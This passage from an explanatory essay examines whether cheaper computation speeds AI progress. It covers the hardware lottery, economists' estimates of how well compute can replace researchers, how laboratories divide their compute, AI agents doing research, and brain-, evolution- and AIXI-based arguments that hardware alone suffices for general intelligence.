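The toy model can include this effect by assuming that the number of distinct ideas researchers test grows as the number of groups raised to a power $b$. The value of $b$ is 1 if every newcomer tries something new and 0 if they all repeat what others are doing. Nobody has measured $b$ either, but if $a$ and $b$ are both 0.5, a thousandfold fall in price multiplies the number of groups by 32 but the number of ideas by only 5.6.

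There is some reason to expect a higher $b$ from universities than from companies. Besiroglu and colleagues describe academic research as more diverse, because companies want improvements they can sell, while a small improvement in a well-explored area has little scientific interest. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, an image model that appeared in 2021. Researchers gave much of the credit for it to its training goal, and controlled experiments showed only years later that they had given the goal too much credit. Khandelwal and colleagues argue that the field settled on one approach too early because few groups could afford the comparison.

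But universities also respond to money. Allen and Taufer report that NSF's total funding held steady in the 2025 fiscal year while the number of new grants fell by about 20%, so the money is going to fewer and larger projects. They suspect that universities then hire staff and buy equipment in the few areas that look fundable, and that researchers who need grants for promotion choose topics likely to win them. They present this as a concern for the community to investigate. If they are right, a researcher with cheap computation might still avoid an unfashionable architecture.

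### The hardware lottery

The price of computation also depends on the kind of computation. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example is the neural network. Researchers had invented backpropagation, the essential training method, by the 1960s, reinvented it twice by the late 1980s, and combined it with networks for images by 1989. But the field didn't accept that deep networks were promising until the 2010s. Hooker blames the ordinary processor, which has to fetch data from memory through a single narrow channel. Neural networks consist mostly of matrix multiplications, which need a lot of data at once but can run in parallel. Graphics processors (GPUs), which were designed for video games, are good at this.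 In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another group did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs, a bigger improvement than falling chip prices could have produced in that time.

Software can have the same effect. Until the mid-1990s, AI students learned the programming languages LISP and Prolog, which suited programs that reason by explicit rules. Writing a neural network in either was cumbersome.

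Hooker's account is plausible but hard to distinguish from Moravec's, because in the decades when neural networks lacked suitable chips, computers were also too slow for learned programs to beat hand-made ones. She concedes that it is hard to tell whether a given idea would have succeeded on other hardware.

Moravec had himself used hardware that did not suit his program. The CM-2, a version of the Connection Machine, was a grid of thousands of tiny processors, and several AI laboratories received one. Hooker says that its makers designed it with logic programming in mind. It worked very well for problems that fit a regular grid, such as simulating stresses in a solid object. In 1992 Moravec spent a sabbatical at Thinking Machines, the manufacturer, trying to run a program that built a map of a robot's surroundings from its sensor readings. The program had to line up two grids repeatedly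 in different positions, and the processors spent their time passing data to one another. Moravec told Hanson that he tried half a dozen arrangements on 4,096 processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS. His desktop workstation gave 20 MIPS, so two of them would have been as fast, cheaper and easier to program. He said that others had the same trouble and that the machines stood mostly idle.

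Moravec concluded that it was better to wait for ordinary computers to improve. Special hardware for robot vision always took about five years to become usable, and by then ordinary computers offered the same power for less money. As long as that held, the hardware lottery was a temporary problem, because general-purpose machines kept catching up and could run any architecture.

Hooker thinks it no longer holds. Ordinary processors are improving more slowly than they used to, and chipmakers now get their gains by designing chips for the operations that existing neural networks use most. She cites capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to better track how the parts of an image fit together. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and on TPUs, Google's AI chips, because they rely on steps other than large matrix multiplications.

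Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new architecture needs only a fifth of the operations that a transformer needs, but runs at a tenth of the speed on the same chip. It then takes twice as long to train, and a researcher who compares running times will conclude that it is worse. If the next generation of chips trains transformers ten times faster and the new architecture only twice as fast, the new architecture will take ten times as long as a transformer. Price-performance would have improved by every usual measure, but the new architecture would be at a greater disadvantage than before.

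Part of the transformer's advantage comes from its software. The techniques that cut Pythia-1B's training from 41 days to 18 include low-level programs that specialists wrote by hand for the transformer's attention step. Khandelwal and colleagues note that such "free-lunch" methods took the field years of research and development. Some of their other techniques, such as dividing a model's data among several GPUs, can help other architectures too. They also timed Mamba, a rival architecture that also has hand-written programs. A Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters would take 133 days to train on four A100s, against 71 days for a Pythia model of the same size. The two training recipes may differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

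A group that wanted a chip suited to its own idea would have to pay for the design. Hooker estimates that a new generation of chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and says that chipmakers need a use that will last more than three years. The expense is far more than a university group could afford, however cheap computation is likely to become. People have long hoped that reprogrammable chips would avoid it. In 1998 Dan Clemmensen, an engineer who joined the discussion of Moravec's essay, guessed that less than $6,000 worth of them would let a desktop computer match Deep Blue's chess power and still do other things. But Hooker found in 2020 that programming even simple methods on such chips was still slow and painful.

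The same concern persists in the era of large language models. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) says text diffusion, which refines a whole passage step by step instead of writing one word after another, could lose to transformers for lack of efficient hardware even if it were better in the long run. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) is more hopeful, arguing that researchers can influence chip design by developing methods for machines that do not exist yet, which gives manufacturers a reason to build them.

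There is some evidence for this. By 2020, the first chips that could save work by skipping zeros inside a network had appeared. But manufacturers took little risk in supporting this feature, because researchers already agreed it would be useful for the networks everyone had. They would not have that ready market for an architecture that only one group believes in.

### Fashion and the new laboratories

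With enough money, a new laboratory could escape most of these constraints. At Hooker's prices, a chip of its own would cost SSI 1 to 3% of the money it has raised. When Sutskever told Patel that there are now more companies than ideas, he blamed incentives more than hardware. He said companies love scaling because it is a low-risk investment, since more data and computation reliably produce a better model, and that it is much harder to invest in sending researchers off to come up with something. A new laboratory that has to convince investors faces the same choice, and cheaper computation also makes scaling cheaper.

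SSI is meant to be an exception. Sutskever thinks the basic weakness of present models is that they generalise far worse than people. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours of practice, without anyone scoring each attempt. Evolution might explain that, since our ancestors needed to see and move well, but it can't easily explain why people also learn mathematics and programming so well, because both are too recent. Sutskever concludes that people probably have some better principle of learning and that a machine could use it too. He wants to build a system that starts out like a very bright 15-year-old who knows little but is eager to learn.

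He would not tell Patel what the principle is, saying that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". It might require a new architecture or only a new way of training. He did discuss value functions, which estimate how well a task is going while it is still under way, so that a system doesn't have to wait for the final result. But he expects them only to make learning more efficient, and says anything they can do can be done more slowly without them.

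SSI therefore adds a group to the field and perhaps a new idea, but cheap computation had little to do with it. SSI raised its money on a plan it keeps secret and, presumably, on Sutskever's record at OpenAI. Secrecy also makes variety less useful. SSI has no obligation to publish if its idea fails, so the next group to have the same idea may use its own computation to learn that it doesn't work.

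## Whether AI progress is limited by computation or by researchers

A laboratory that gets ten times as much computing power will not do ten times as much research if it lacks people to design the experiments and interpret the results. How much it gains depends on how well computation can replace researchers. Hanson asked Moravec in 1998 for a formula that combines computation and researchers. Economists who study AI now have one, but they don't know its most important number, which measures how easily one can replace the other.

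### A formula for people and machines

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula from economics, the production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)\,L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

$F$ is research effort, $K$ is research compute, $L$ is research labour, and $\gamma$ is the weight of computation, between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, describes how easily one input replaces the other. If computation becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs will use about $\sigma$% more computation per researcher. When $\sigma$ is exactly 1, the formula becomes $K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$. Economists call the inputs substitutes when $\sigma$ is above 1 and complements when it is below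 1.

Suppose that both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight, and that the laboratory hires more researchers without buying any more computation. Its research effort then grows by these factors:

| Elasticity | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | no ceiling |

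Below 1 there is a ceiling, because additional researchers mostly wait for experiments to finish.

Faster hardware is the reverse case, in which computation increases and the number of researchers stays the same. From this balanced starting point, the results are the same. Ten times the computation increases research effort by 8% at an elasticity of 0.1 and by a factor of 3.2 at an elasticity of 1.

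Research groups rarely have labour and computation in balance. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.1, a tenfold rise in computing power increases research effort 9.3-fold for a group with ten units of labour and one of computation, while a group with one unit of labour and ten of computation gains practically nothing. So if people and machines are strong complements, a fall in the price of computation would help a few doctoral students sharing four GPUs proportionally much more than a company with idle chips.

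More research effort doesn't mean proportionally faster progress. Whitfill and Wu relate the two as follows:

$$\dot{A} = \theta A^{\phi} F^{\lambda}$$

$A$ is the quality of the algorithms, $\dot{A}$ is the rate at which it improves, and $\theta$ is a constant. If $\phi$ is below 1, each proportional improvement is harder to find than the last. The exponent $\lambda$ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work. If $\lambda$ were 0.5, ten times the effort would make progress only 3.2 times as fast.

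### Two answers from the same four companies

To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu assembled 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They measured how the ratio of computation to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of computation.

Most of the data are rough. They measured labour by total headcount, which includes product and operations staff. Wages came from financial statements or, where there were none, from sources such as job postings and salary websites. For the price of computation, they used rental rates for the chips each company was probably using. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of estimated training compute for every company in every year, based on a 1:3 ratio that the press had reported at OpenAI in 2024.

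With the formula above, the estimated elasticity is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Computation became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies increased their computation per employee by an even larger factor, as would be expected if they could easily use computation in place of people.

Their second version replaces $K$ with the number of experiments near the size of a frontier model, which they calculate by dividing research compute by training compute. This version fits the idea that researchers need larger experiments as models grow, as they would if the remaining improvements depend on scale. Training runs grew faster than computation got cheaper, so these experiments became more expensive relative to staff. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on them, apparently because they couldn't use people instead. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, with a standard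 error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

In the second version, faster hardware alone does little to increase research effort. A laboratory that uses cheaper chips to make its research compute and its training runs ten times as large gets a larger model, but it can run no more frontier-sized experiments than before, so its research effort doesn't increase. If it keeps its training runs at the old size, it can run ten times as many experiments, but at an elasticity near zero it also needs about ten times as many researchers to benefit.

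Neither estimate is reliable. When Whitfill and Wu recalculated compute prices, the first fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, although it is now below 1, the value that separates substitutes from complements. When the data are limited to 2020 onwards, the estimate is 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, which is compatible with either substitutes or complements.

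The second estimate stayed between −0.77 and 0.13 in all their checks, but the one-third assumption weakens it more. As they acknowledge, the assumption amounts to holding the number of frontier experiments constant for a decade, although that number is one of the two inputs they want to study. Any error in estimated training compute also enters both sides of their second equation, which would tend to push the estimate down, possibly below zero.

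The ratio of 1:3 is doubtful even for 2024. Epoch AI notes that the reported $1 billion for research was a cost spread over several years, and estimates that the real figure for 2024 was $2 billion, compared with $3 billion for training. It adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates research from training.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the earlier findings of Whitfill and Wu, two of its nine authors, inconclusive. It proposes that laboratories give teams random amounts of labour and computation and compare the results. Because this would be expensive, it also suggests asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both.

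### A forecast with computation as the only input

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) avoid estimating the unknown elasticity by assuming that experimental compute alone drives better algorithms. They chose this assumption mainly because it is plausible and keeps the mathematics simple. They forecast METR's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate.

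In this model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Experimental compute improves the algorithms, but each improvement is harder than the last, so the growth rate of their quality eventually settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow together, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to theirs, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the time horizon.

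The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending on computation, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI systems would then complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years. Harder milestones come later, so more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same methods but differ in size. In both families, the time horizon grew with training compute at about the same rate but seemed to level off for the largest models. If the levelling off is real, the delays get longer, and even a one-week time horizon would arrive seven years late instead of two. The projected dates are based on the seven-month doubling time of 2019 to 2025, so a faster trend would bring them all forward.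 The slowdown in compute growth had not begun by September 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had committed about $50 billion to computation for that year, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add researchers to their model, with an elasticity of 1 and a weight of 0.67 for labour. This hardly changes the forecast. If the growth of computation halves, the growth of the time horizon falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

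Their figures imply that ten times the computation for both training and experiments, with the same staff, would eventually make the time horizon about 4 times as long, while ten times the researchers with the same computation would make it about 1.9 times as long. Computation has more effect because it helps both in discovering methods and in training the model that uses them. Training alone accounts for a factor of 2.8. An older estimate by Cottier and colleagues, that salaries were about a third of the cost of developing a model, suggests a lower weight for labour, which changes the two factors to 5.5 and 1.4. Computation has the larger effect under both weights, but only if the elasticity is close to 1, which nobody has established.

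### How laboratories divide their computation

When chips get cheaper, a company can use the extra ones for experiments, for a larger final training run or for serving its users. The available figures show how differently companies choose:

| Company and period | Spending on computation | Research, training and internal use | Serving users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | 74% | 26% |
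| OpenAI, 2025 | about $17 billion | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.3 billion | at least 51% | at most 49% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | at least 66% | at most 34% |

The OpenAI figures are from Epoch AI, which based them on press reports and company disclosures. The 2024 figures originally came from investor documents that included projections for the last quarter. The Anthropic figures come from its filing for a stock market listing, as analysed in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The percentages are partly the outlet's estimates, and Anthropic does not disclose how it divides research from training.

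Companies behind the frontier could presumably skip some experiments by copying what works and spend a larger share of their research budget on final training runs. Denain and Wu found this plausible for MiniMax, but Z.ai divided its spending much as OpenAI did.

The figures only partly support Sutskever's argument that SSI's rivals must spend much of their computation on serving customers. OpenAI spent about half of its budget on this in 2025. But Anthropic had at least $5.9 billion left for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 alone, about twice what SSI has raised in total.

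Customer demand makes research more expensive, because a chip running an experiment could be earning revenue instead. Anthropic manages its computation as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and says that customers have consistently wanted more than it has. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on computation rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Because the shortage Anthropic describes is in what it can supply to customers, it is evidence that computation is scarce, but not that researchers have too little of it.

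Computing power at the frontier has also grown faster than staff. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. Total staff at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year over roughly the same period, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. If computation and people were strong complements and people were the scarce input, much of the new research hardware would have been wasted, and one would expect companies to have stopped buying more of it.

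### When AI systems supply the labour

AI companies increasingly give research work to agents, AI systems that carry out a task by themselves, for example by writing a program, running it and correcting the errors. Whitfill and Wu consider agents that can fully replace a human researcher. Research labour is then

$$L = H + \frac{A\,K_{\text{inf}}}{c}$$

where $H$ is the number of human researchers, $K_{\text{inf}}$ is the computation available for running AI systems, and $c$ is the amount needed to run one AI researcher. Better algorithms, a higher $A$, make it possible to run more copies on the same hardware.

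If nearly all the researchers are AI systems, computation supplies both the researchers and the experiments. Ten times the hardware then provides ten times as many of each, and research effort rises tenfold whatever the elasticity. In the balanced example with human researchers, the same hardware increase raised effort by between 8% and 4.6-fold. The exception is again the version with frontier-sized experiments, where the gain disappears if training runs also grow tenfold and the elasticity is near zero.

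Without new hardware, AI agents would speed up research less, because better algorithms would multiply the researchers but not the experiments. If the elasticity is below 1, research effort would run into the ceiling in the first table. Whitfill and Wu show that in that case progress could accelerate without limit only if $\phi$ were above 1, meaning that each proportional improvement makes the next one easier. They find this implausible, because a fixed human staff could then also produce runaway progress.

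When experiments are in short supply, extra research labour makes the hardware for them more valuable, even if labour and compute are substitutes. In the balanced example, after labour grows tenfold, an extra unit of research compute adds 2.2 times as much effort as before at an elasticity of 0.1, 3.2 times as much at 1 and 1.8 times as much at 2.58.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates whether better AI could already speed up AI research enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or hardware. It measures AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year while research effort also tripled. Multiplying training compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the index. For progress to keep accelerating this way, each additional point would have to raise research effort by at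 least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

The score rose 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers reported that using Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

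According to the paper, even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4% per point. Researchers also do work that AI does not speed up, so total research effort grows by less than these figures.

The other 2026 figures from inside the laboratories are also self-reported. Anthropic says its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code are a poor measure of research. It also says Mythos Preview made better research decisions than its human researchers in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started below 1%, and the increase doesn't show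 that the models discovered anything.

The companies have a financial interest in such numbers. Thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the core business plan in Anthropic's filing is to have AI improve AI, and that the company claims it will otherwise lose to its rivals.

Progress can also speed up for a while and then stall. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a training process with two necessary steps, only one of which AI can improve. If each step takes half the computation, reducing one to zero saves only half the total, and any further savings must come from the other. The paper predicts that AI will help most where results take little computation to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less where they take a lot, such as designing new architectures. Agents may therefore propose more architectures than a laboratory has the computation to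 test.

### Who could afford artificial researchers

Suppose an AI system could do research as well as a human researcher while running on one chip rented for $2 an hour. A year of uninterrupted work would cost about $17,500, or $1,750 if computation became ten times cheaper. A university group that could never hire the engineers to run a large experiment could afford several of these systems. Faster hardware would then ease both the shortage of chips and the shortage of staff that Besiroglu and colleagues describe.

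But the gap between rich and poor groups could also widen. A hypothetical company with 5,000 staff and 1.7 million chips would have 1,000 times as many people as a university group with five people and four chips, and about 400,000 times as many chips. As long as people do the research, the 1,000-fold difference in staff limits the company's advantage in ideas. If AI systems running on the chips do the research instead, the company's advantage in labour grows towards 400,000-fold. Cheaper chips don't reduce that advantage if everyone can buy them at the same price.

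Copying would help the smaller groups, but probably not enough for them to catch up. Epoch AI doubts that leaks from leading companies can make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Even a rival that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months for a training run, while the leaders continued to improve.

Current agents give rich groups less of an advantage than this suggests, because spending more on them soon brings little further progress. METR tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, where each 1% gain in speed costs an estimated $2,500 of human work. The agents' first improvements cost much less, but according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, their progress nearly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. A small group could afford most of the improvements these agents can find, but so could everyone else, and they may all find the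 same ones.

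## Arguments that enough hardware would produce general intelligence

The sufficiency claim is that enough hardware would produce general intelligence without anyone having to find new ideas. People have argued for it by comparing computers with brains, by proposing to repeat evolution, by imagining a search through all possible programs, and by scaling up a learning method that already works. The computation required ranges from what a gaming computer can do to more than any machine could ever supply, depending mostly on how much people already know about how to produce intelligence.

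### Matching the brain

Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because roboticists had written programs that do a similar job. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each carries signals about edges or movement in one patch of the image, and Moravec assumed that the retina processes ten images a second. A robot vision program takes about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so matching the retina takes

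$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9\ \text{instructions per second} = 1{,}000\ \text{MIPS}$$

Hans Moravec estimated that matching the retina's processing would take 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The human brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated 10⁸ MIPS for the whole brain. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense once such a computer cost about $1,000, and he expected suitable computers in the 2020s.

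His speed forecast was about right. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, gives 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s for Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. If one FLOP counts as one instruction, which is only roughly true, that is 83 million MIPS.

Memory has lagged far behind. Moravec assumed that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the junctions between neurons) stores one byte, for a total of 100 terabytes. This fitted his observation that computers have about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS. Byrnes assumes a card with 16 gigabytes, about 6,000 times less than Moravec's estimate.

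The target of 10⁸ MIPS is also uncertain. In the 1998 discussion that Hanson opened, Anders Sandberg objected that the retina may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain because it is flat and highly optimised. He found that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's figure might be 10 to 100 times too small, but this count implies that it is too large. He then made a second estimate from the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He assumed about 10⁸ columns of neurons with 10¹⁴ links between them, each carrying 100 signals a second, and got 10¹⁰ MIPS.

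Sandberg's two methods therefore give estimates that differ by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If computation per dollar grows 49% a year, the hardware would become affordable 17 to 23 years later under the higher estimate than under the lower one. Moravec replied that volume is a better measure than the number of neurons, because evolution can build either two small neurons or one twice as large with the same resources.

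Moravec also checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue played about as well as Kasparov with the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and the result depends on how well the chess program uses its hardware. If better algorithms are worth a hundredfold increase in computation, as the later comparison with Stockfish suggests, the same reasoning would put Kasparov's efficiency at about 1/3,000.

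A more serious problem is that a computer as fast as the brain does nothing until somebody programs it. Moravec could calculate the retina's 1,000 MIPS only because programmers had already worked out how to detect an edge in 100 instructions. Nobody had comparable programs for planning or conversation. When he scaled up from the retina, he assumed that such programs would be about as efficient as edge detection. Dan Clemmensen, who thought in 1998 that cheap reprogrammable chips could already supply the speed, joked that human-level AI was now "merely" a small matter of programming.

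Simulating a brain neuron by neuron might avoid the programming, but it would require a detailed map of a brain and much more computation. Moravec's figure works out to 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate one. Copying a machine without knowing which details matter can take a lot of computation, which Byrnes illustrates with the Super Nintendo, a video game console that ran at about 3 megahertz. In the 1990s, programs that imitated it well enough to play its games ran on 25-megahertz computers, but in 2011 a perfectly faithful imitation had trouble running at full speed on a 3,000-megahertz computer.

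### McCarthy's opposite view

McCarthy (2007), Moravec's former adviser, wrote in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* that the computers of 30 years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". The VAX of 1977 ran at 1 MIPS, and Moravec's estimate of the speed required was 100 million times higher.

McCarthy reasoned that when a computer needs a great deal of computation to do what a person does, its programmers have not understood the mental processes involved. He thought Deep Blue's search through millions of positions was a substitute for that understanding, and that a program that thought about chess properly would need to examine far fewer. He complained that the field had turned chess into a competition, as if geneticists had spent their time racing fruit flies.

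Chess has since given McCarthy's view some support, as Stockfish has reached Deep Blue's level on a 1994 desktop computer. Go supports it less. In 2007, when Go programs were very bad, McCarthy thought they lacked the human ability to divide the board into smaller positions and analyse each one. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero later surpassed human players by learning from games against itself. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (Branwen, 2020) cites an OpenAI estimate that training AlphaGo Zero took about half as much computation as training the language model GPT-3, or roughly 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. A VAX computer performing a million operations a second would have needed about five billion years to do the same amount of computation.

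That doesn't refute McCarthy, because somebody may yet find a way to learn Go with far less computing power. His view seems hard to refute at all, since no number of failures on slow computers would prove that a better program is impossible.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has made a claim nearly as strong as McCarthy's. In a conversation that Byrnes quotes, he said that a superintelligence could probably fit human-equivalent intelligence onto a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He thought people might eventually manage it on a home computer from 1995, after perhaps a hundred or a thousand years of work. Byrnes knows of no written argument for these claims. He cites one objection, which also applies to McCarthy, that handling live video takes at least a few operations per pixel in each frame, which would already be too much for a 286.

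### Repeating evolution

Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding it, so perhaps a big enough computer could do the same. Moravec told Hanson that trial and error should be able to produce AI because evolution had needed no more than about 10¹⁸ "survival experiments", including all the failures. He didn't explain how he got this number, and it may be far too low, since there may well be more insects than that alive today. His argument was also about engineers, who learn from their failures and had already made much of the same progress. Still, his number can be used to estimate roughly how much computing blind repetition would take.

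Ajeya Cotra used biological quantities of this sort as "anchors" in a draft report on AI timelines. Her evolution anchor is the computation that nervous systems have performed over evolutionary history. Her lifetime anchor, which Byrnes discusses in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, is the computation that one person's brain performs while that person grows up. She assumed the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, roughly the median in a study by Joe Carlsmith, and multiplied this by 30 years (about 10⁹ seconds) to get 10²⁴ FLOP. She then multiplied by about 1,000, partly because human inventions tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts.

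The table's prices for these amounts assume, as before, that a chip costs $2 an hour and runs at a quarter of its peak. The two evolution rows use Moravec's 10¹⁸ trials. Each trial is one day in the life of a housefly in the cheaper row and a human childhood in the other. Moravec rated a housefly's brain at 100 MIPS.

| What the computer repeats | FLOP | Cost now | Years until it costs $1 billion, at 49% a year |
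|---|---|---|---|
| One childhood | 10²⁴ | $2.2 million | 0 |
| One childhood, with Cotra's factor of 1,000 | 10²⁷ | $2.2 billion | 2 |
| Evolution, one fly-day per trial | 10³¹ | $19 trillion | 25 |
| Evolution, one childhood per trial | 10⁴² | $2.2 × 10²⁴ | 89 |

The evolution rows exclude the computing power needed to simulate a world for the animals to live in, which could exceed the amount needed to simulate their brains. They also depend on prices continuing to fall at the recent rate for decades, which may not happen.

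The evolution anchor is a much larger amount of computation than the lifetime anchor because it includes the search for a good learning method. The lifetime anchor covers only the use of one, since a baby starts with a brain that evolution has already designed. Developers who relied on faster hardware without new ideas would need the larger amount.

Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%. By her estimate, 10²⁴ FLOP would have cost about $10 million in 2019, so some company could probably have built a transformative system already if that were enough. Byrnes replies that companies could not have built one without the right algorithm, which nobody had found. By 2025 companies were training frontier models with 10 to 100 times that much computation, so the amount of computation alone can no longer be the obstacle.

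Byrnes also rejects the factor of 1,000, because Carlsmith had already converted the brain's activity into computer operations, so adding a penalty for human engineering counts the same inefficiency twice. Byrnes thinks the factor should be below 1, because programmers can often replace a group of neurons with something simpler. For example, one line of code containing a sine function can replace thirty neurons that pass a wave of activity around in a loop.

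Yudkowsky replies more generally that the computation a task needs depends on the method, so the amount biology used is little evidence of how much a machine that works differently would need. On this view, the evolution anchor is at best an upper limit, because someone who understands learning could skip most of evolution's search.

The computation needed to rerun evolution once may not be an upper limit on what it would take to produce intelligence. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom have examined an objection based on observation selection effects. Anyone able to ask how hard it was for intelligence to evolve must live on a planet where it did, even if that happens on only one planet in a billion. Our existence therefore doesn't show that a second run of the same length would succeed, and a computer might have to repeat the whole history a billion times.

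Crows and octopuses are clever, although their lineages separated from ours very long ago, and humans would exist even if these animals had not become clever. This suggests that evolution can reach at least their level of intelligence fairly often. It is weaker evidence about the last step to human intelligence, which happened only once.

### Searching every program

If enough hardware means an unlimited amount, the sufficiency claim is close to a theorem. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined an idealised agent called AIXI, which at every step considers all the programs that could have produced its observations so far. It gives a program $q$ with a length of $\ell(q)$ bits the weight

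$$w(q) = 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

so a 100-bit explanation counts 1,024 times as much as a 110-bit one. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over all these programs by weight. Nobody has to tell it anything about physics or language, because some of the programs already describe them.

No computer can run AIXI. Some programs never finish, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. McCarthy mentions a related result, that proving a program to be the shortest for its output is an unsolvable problem. Hutter therefore also defined a bounded version, which considers only programs up to a length of $\ell$ bits and lets each run for at most $t$ steps. Its cost for each decision is roughly

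$$t \times 2^{\ell}$$

Each additional bit of program length doubles the computation needed for the search. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, a computer a thousand times as fast can search programs that are ten bits longer, which is barely more than one character of text. At 49% growth a year, computers take about 17 years to become a thousand times as fast.

If a laboratory has 10²⁶ FLOP, about as much as a large training run of 2025, and spends a million operations on each program, it can test every program up to about 66 bits, or eight characters. Testing every program up to 1,000 bits, about the length of a sentence, would take more than 10³⁰⁰ operations. Price-performance would have to keep growing at 49% a year for another 1,600 years to reach that, and physical limits would stop the growth long before then. Branwen therefore counts AIXI among the algorithms that solve AI in theory but need computers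 bigger than the universe.

The search would take less computation if many different programs produced intelligence, since it could stop at the first one found. It would take more if a program had to learn from experience before anyone could tell whether it worked. If each test required a childhood's worth of learning, at 10²⁴ FLOP, the laboratory could test only 100 programs.

Blind search falls far short of what evolution achieved. Testing 10¹⁸ random genomes is enough to get about 60 bits right, but the human genome has a few billion bits. Evolution got further by keeping partial successes and building on them. A computer can do the same if somebody gives it a way to recognise partial successes, but finding a good way to do so is one of the ideas that enough hardware was supposed to make unnecessary.

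### Enlarging a simple learner

Training a neural network is a search that builds on partial success, because each small change to the network's weights starts from the result of the last. The ideas needed for general intelligence may therefore already exist, with only greater scale still required. This is the most popular form today of the claim that enough hardware would be sufficient.

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton pointed to chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers first wrote their own knowledge of the subject into their programs, but general methods running on faster machines later did better. His lesson is about which ideas researchers should look for, and he recommends search and learning.

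The strong scaling hypothesis also depends on an idea, because it claims that enough hardware would produce general intelligence once researchers have found an architecture that scales. As Branwen defines it, they can then simply train larger and larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well at all the training tasks.

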